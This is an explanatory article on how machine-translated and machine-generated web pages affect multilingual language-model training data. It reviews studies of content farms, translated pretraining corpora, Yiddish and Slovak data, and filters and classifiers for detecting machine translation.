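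The first inspection covered only Slovenian and Croatian and the second covered all seven languages, which could explain part of the fifteenfold rise, but hardly most of it. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues think the likely cause is the spread of text-generation tools. They don't count MT separately, so it's unclear from the figure whether translated text grew. Their crawls also start from national domains such as .si and .hr, while a site with 25 language editions is more likely to use a .com address. The crawler follows links to such sites but probably undercounts them.

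In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan had an AI agent search for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, another corpus filtered from Common Crawl, and had a native speaker label samples of its findings. The largest defect was a machine-generated content farm spread over 2,851 free web addresses. It had passed all the corpus's filters and accounts for 5.3 percent of the 26.5 million documents and 12.3 percent of the words.

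The farm is almost absent before 2022 and peaks in a crawl from early 2023, where it makes up 38.7 percent of the Slovak documents. That crawl came only a couple of months after the release of ChatGPT, which seems early for chatbot text on this scale. Older software, possibly including MT, may therefore have produced much of the farm, but the study doesn't establish what software was used.

The agent also flagged 73,835 documents on sites whose addresses begin with "slo.", and labelled them a machine-translated farm. Katz and colleagues used the same kind of evidence, a language code in the address, for Yiddish. But the native speaker judged only 1 of 14 sampled documents defective, about the same rate as in a random sample of the corpus. The speaker was judging whether each document was usable Slovak, not whether software had translated it, so the pages may well be MT that reads acceptably.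 The speaker also gave 12 of the 14 labels before Šuppa and colleagues had made clear that a fluent page built only to hold links or keywords counts as junk. Still, a language code in an address seems to be a much better sign of bad text in Yiddish than in Slovak, which has more training data and presumably better MT.

Meanwhile, the supply of English source text has changed. For *DeGenTWeb* (2026), Sichang Steven He and colleagues ran a detector over 117,069 English-language sites in Common Crawl to find those whose prose comes mostly from large language models. The share rose from 2.0 percent of sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0 percent of those first archived in the first half of 2025. It then dipped, which the researchers suspect is because their detector misses text from newer models, as it did in their tests.

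These sites resemble the ones that Thompson and colleagues guessed at. According to He and colleagues, 79.6 percent of them have a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9 percent of other sites. One group of 18 sites shares a single Google advertising account and has published more than 290,000 posts on topics such as recipes and home life, each site under an invented author. Many of the other sites belong to plumbers, clinics and software companies that want customers, so advertising is not the only incentive.

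The study looked only at English, so we don't know whether anyone translates these sites into many languages. If they do, the low-effort articles reaching small languages are now machine-written as well as machine-translated. But a publisher with a language model no longer needs to start from an English article. The model can write separate pages in Slovak and Yoruba from the same prompt. Their sentences aren't translations of each other, so counting parallel sentences would miss most of these pages.

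## Poor source text and poor translation as separate problems for training data

Machine-translated web text can harm a language model in two ways. Translation errors make the text less fluent and less accurate, and Thompson and colleagues expect that models trained on it could write less fluently and make up more facts. They also warn that, because of the selection bias, the text may be of lower quality "even before considering MT errors". The two problems can occur separately:

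| | Good translation | Poor translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Good source text** | Useful content in natural language | Useful content in clumsy or wrong wording |
| **Poor source text** | Fluent text with little content | Little content, badly worded |

Better translation software can fix poor translation but not poor source text. A model trained on perfect Icelandic translations of low-effort English articles would learn good Icelandic and not much else. Better software also doesn't improve pages that are already in the archive. Website owners have been adding machine translations to the web for many years, using the systems they had at the time, so much of that text is probably very poor by modern standards.

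Someone could measure the two harms separately by training four models, one for each cell of the table, on equal amounts of text. The closest experiments so far cover only some of the cells.

### Translating good English text

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, tested what happens when mediocre software translates good text. They translated about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected by software for their educational value, into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. Their translation model, NLLB-200-1.3B, works on one sentence at a time. They picked a small version to see how much noisy translation would hurt pretraining.

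They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, TransWebLLM, from scratch on about 1.5 trillion tokens of the translations and the English originals. They tested it on reasoning, common sense and school science, and compared its accuracy with that of other small models:

| Model | Average of nine non-English languages | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM (1.3B) | 43.8 | 44.4 | 38.7 |
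| Gemma (2.6B) | 43.8 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 42.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1.3B) | 40.4 | 38.3 | 31.8 |

TransWebLLM also beat a model built for Swahili (40.6) and a larger one built for Welsh (37.1). It was trained on far less text than Llama 3.2 (9 trillion tokens) or Qwen2.5 (18 trillion). It was behind both Gemma and Qwen2.5 in French, Russian and Spanish.

So sentence-by-sentence translation doesn't ruin good source text. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how much the source's quality mattered, because Wang and colleagues trained no model on translations of poor English text. TransWebLLM's lead in Swahili and Welsh could come partly from quantity, since it was trained on more than 100 billion tokens in each. It also did poorly on Global-MMLU, a harder four-option test of knowledge, where it averaged 25.7 percent, about what guessing would give, while Qwen2.5 averaged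 47.3.

A smaller experiment by the same team kept the source text fixed and changed the translator. They had Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, translate part of FineWeb-Edu into French, German and Spanish in longer chunks, which keeps the sentences more coherent. The model trained on these translations averaged 47.16 across the three languages and English, and the one trained on NLLB's translations of the same text averaged 46.65. The gap is small, but both translators are modern, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage machine translation from 2010 does.

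Oepen and colleagues have since applied the same method to more languages. For HPLT 3.0, they sampled 28 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and 100 billion from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, another English web corpus, and translated both into 36 languages and language variants, including Icelandic, Irish and Maltese, producing about 3.3 trillion tokens. They call their first small training experiments encouraging, but want much closer study of the risks before developers rely on such text.

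### Changing the source text

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of source quality in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, the English part of mC4, or a mix of the two, using the English originals, French translations, or both. On tests of common sense and general knowledge, models trained on the mix in one language, or on FineWeb-Edu in both languages, scored less than 1 percent below models trained on FineWeb-Edu in the test language alone. Every model trained only on mC4 did much worse.

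The French comparison is flawed because different systems translated the two sources. But Wang and colleagues found a half-point gap between translators, which suggests that the choice of system can't explain a large difference. The English models, which involved no translation, also showed the drop.

But mC4 is ordinary web text, not low-effort articles, and a model trained on educational pages has an advantage on school-science questions. The experiment therefore shows that translated educational text beats translated ordinary text on such tests. Whether low-effort articles are worse than ordinary text, and by how much, is still untested.

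### What translated English leaves out

A well-chosen English source has its own bias, since it contains little of what speakers of another language write about themselves. Most of the tests that TransWebLLM did well on are adaptations of English ones. But Indonesians wrote COPAL-ID from scratch. In each question, the model has to choose the likelier of two causes or effects of a local situation. TransWebLLM scored 48.8 percent, no better than chance.

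Wang and colleagues then continued the training with a mixture of about half ordinary web text in the ten languages. This web text came to about 45 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the total. The COPAL-ID score rose to 57.6, and the score on French grammar and vocabulary rose from 65.1 to 74.8. The researchers didn't run a control with only more translated text, but after 1.5 trillion tokens of it, another 45 billion would probably not have raised the scores that much.

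The Indonesian part of the added text was a random sample of mC4. It presumably contained some machine-translated junk, but the model still learned things from it that it had not learned from the translated educational pages. A developer who replaced a language's web text with translations of good English would lose what the web text adds.

Seto and colleagues found something similar in Chinese. They compared FineWeb-Edu, translated into Chinese, with a Chinese collection selected in the same way. Models trained on the translated text scored lower on CMMLU, a knowledge test in Chinese, which they attributed to topics that English pages cover less. Translation errors could also explain some of the gap, because the Chinese collection needed no translation.

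### The Yiddish model

Katz and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained on text from sources they had checked. They continued training Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, on 915 million words of Yiddish plus some English. Their benchmark has 14 evaluations, including translation, grammar and finding names in historical documents. With five worked examples per task, the Yiddish model averaged 62.6, compared with 57.0 for Gemma-2 9B, the best of the other models, 56.8 for Llama 3.1 8B itself, and 54.7 for Qwen3 8B.

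This doesn't measure the benefit of removing translated junk, because the researchers did not train a second model on the uncleaned web text. The new corpus is also about three times the size of the Yiddish in mC4, and 79 percent of its words come from digitized books that are not in the web corpus. More Yiddish of almost any kind might have helped. The largest gains, 14 to 16 points over Llama, were in translation from English into Yiddish. On two tests that were themselves machine-translated into Yiddish, Qwen3 scored higher than the new model.

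In one translation test, the models used words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin less often than the native speakers who wrote the original Yiddish sentences. These words made up 6.2 percent of the content words in the originals. When the models translated the English versions into Yiddish, the share was 4.7 percent for the Yiddish model and 1.6 percent for Llama. The usual Yiddish word for "perhaps", *efsher*, appears 99 times in the originals and never in Llama's translations.

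Katz and colleagues connect this to the machine-translated pages in web corpora, which use such words about a third as often as native pages do. Those pages may be part of the cause, but they can't be all of it, because Llama uses the words only about a quarter as often as the originals do, which is less than training on translated pages alone would predict. Llama may have been trained on too little Yiddish and used German in place of what it hadn't learned.

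### Filtering by parallelism

Thompson and colleagues propose filtering training data by multi-way parallelism. For paired text, a developer would drop sentence pairs that come from large tuples. For text in a single language, the developer could look up each sentence on a page and drop the page if most of its sentences exist in many languages. The paper doesn't suggest a cutoff or test whether the filter improves a model.

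Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025), in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, got better English–Sinhala and English–Tamil translation systems from ccMatrix by using simpler filters, which removed near-duplicates and sentences of fewer than five words. Such filters would also remove some highly parallel text, because it tends to be short, but the researchers didn't examine parallelism.

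Filtering by parallelism would also remove a lot of scripture, law and government text, which people legitimately publish in many languages. The topic figures for English allow a rough estimate of the loss. If English sentences have the same distribution of tuple sizes as the whole corpus, dropping everything found in eight or more languages would remove about 16 percent of Conversation/Opinion, the casual text the filter is meant to remove, but also about 14 percent of Religion and 9 percent of Law/Government.

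Small languages whose web text is mostly scripture could lose far more, since a strict cutoff could delete most of it. A developer might want less scripture in the training data, but that is a separate decision from removing junk. Katz and colleagues had the same problem with government portals, some of which carry genuine Yiddish pages alongside many other languages. Exempting known religious and official sites would reduce the damage, but someone would have to compile the list for each language.

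Parallelism also can't distinguish between the rows of the table at the start of this section. Every document in HPLT's synthetic corpus exists in dozens of languages, so if those translations were posted online, the filter would treat them the same way as the tips for boat owners.

### Plug-in rules, classifiers and quality filters

Rules that detect translation plug-ins avoid the problem with scripture because they depend on how a page was made, not on how many versions it has. Thompson and colleagues report, from private correspondence and without figures, that such rules removed most of ParaCrawl's pairs in low-resource languages that MT supports. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a similar step, in which software discards any page whose source code contains tags or attributes that indicate MT.

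This has to happen before anyone extracts the text, so it can't clean a corpus that exists only as plain text. It also misses translations that a site owner made elsewhere and pasted in.

A classifier needs only the text itself to judge whether a translation is human or machine. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained two language models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, to make this distinction. They used 3,000 training examples for each of Swahili and Afrikaans, drawn from FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences. They also tested the classifiers on SMOL, which is more conversational. The scores below average the accuracy on human and on machine text, so guessing would give 0.50. The longer passages have up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences.

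| Classifier and input | Afrikaans, FLORES+ | Afrikaans, SMOL | Swahili, FLORES+ | Swahili, SMOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, one sentence | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| mDeBERTa, longer passage | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, one sentence | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| XLM-R, longer passage | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Longer passages help both classifiers on every test set, so a developer should classify passages or pages rather than single sentences. Even a score of 0.84 would mean losing a lot of human text, though. If a classifier is right 84 percent of the time on both kinds of text, and 30 percent of a language's web text is MT, filtering would cut the MT share to about 8 percent but also throw away 16 percent of the human text.

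The classifiers may be less accurate on the real web. The Swahili and Afrikaans tests used only the four translation systems that the classifiers were trained on. In English and Spanish, Yemanberhan and colleagues also tested unfamiliar systems, and the classifiers caught less of those systems' output. All the human text in the study is translated, so the study doesn't measure how often the classifiers would flag a forum post that a Swahili speaker wrote from scratch.

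Asking a chatbot to identify machine translations works less well. Given no examples, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 caught 14 to 46 percent of them in Swahili and 23 to 33 percent in Afrikaans. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Better translation also makes some detectors less useful. On longer passages across all the languages tested, mDeBERTa caught 88 percent of the worst translations but only 55 percent of the best, although XLM-R showed no such decline. As MT improves, a detector like mDeBERTa will miss more of the fluent translations of low-quality articles.

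Judging the content directly makes more sense for poor source text. Seto and colleagues trained a filter on English examples of good and bad text, using a model that represents sentences from different languages in a shared space, then applied it to French, German and Chinese. Models trained on the text it selected did 2 to 4 percent better. Such a filter could drop the boat tips in any language and keep a good translation of an encyclopedia article. But it kept only about a tenth of the text, and few low-resource languages have enough text to discard that much. Its standard of quality also comes entirely from English.
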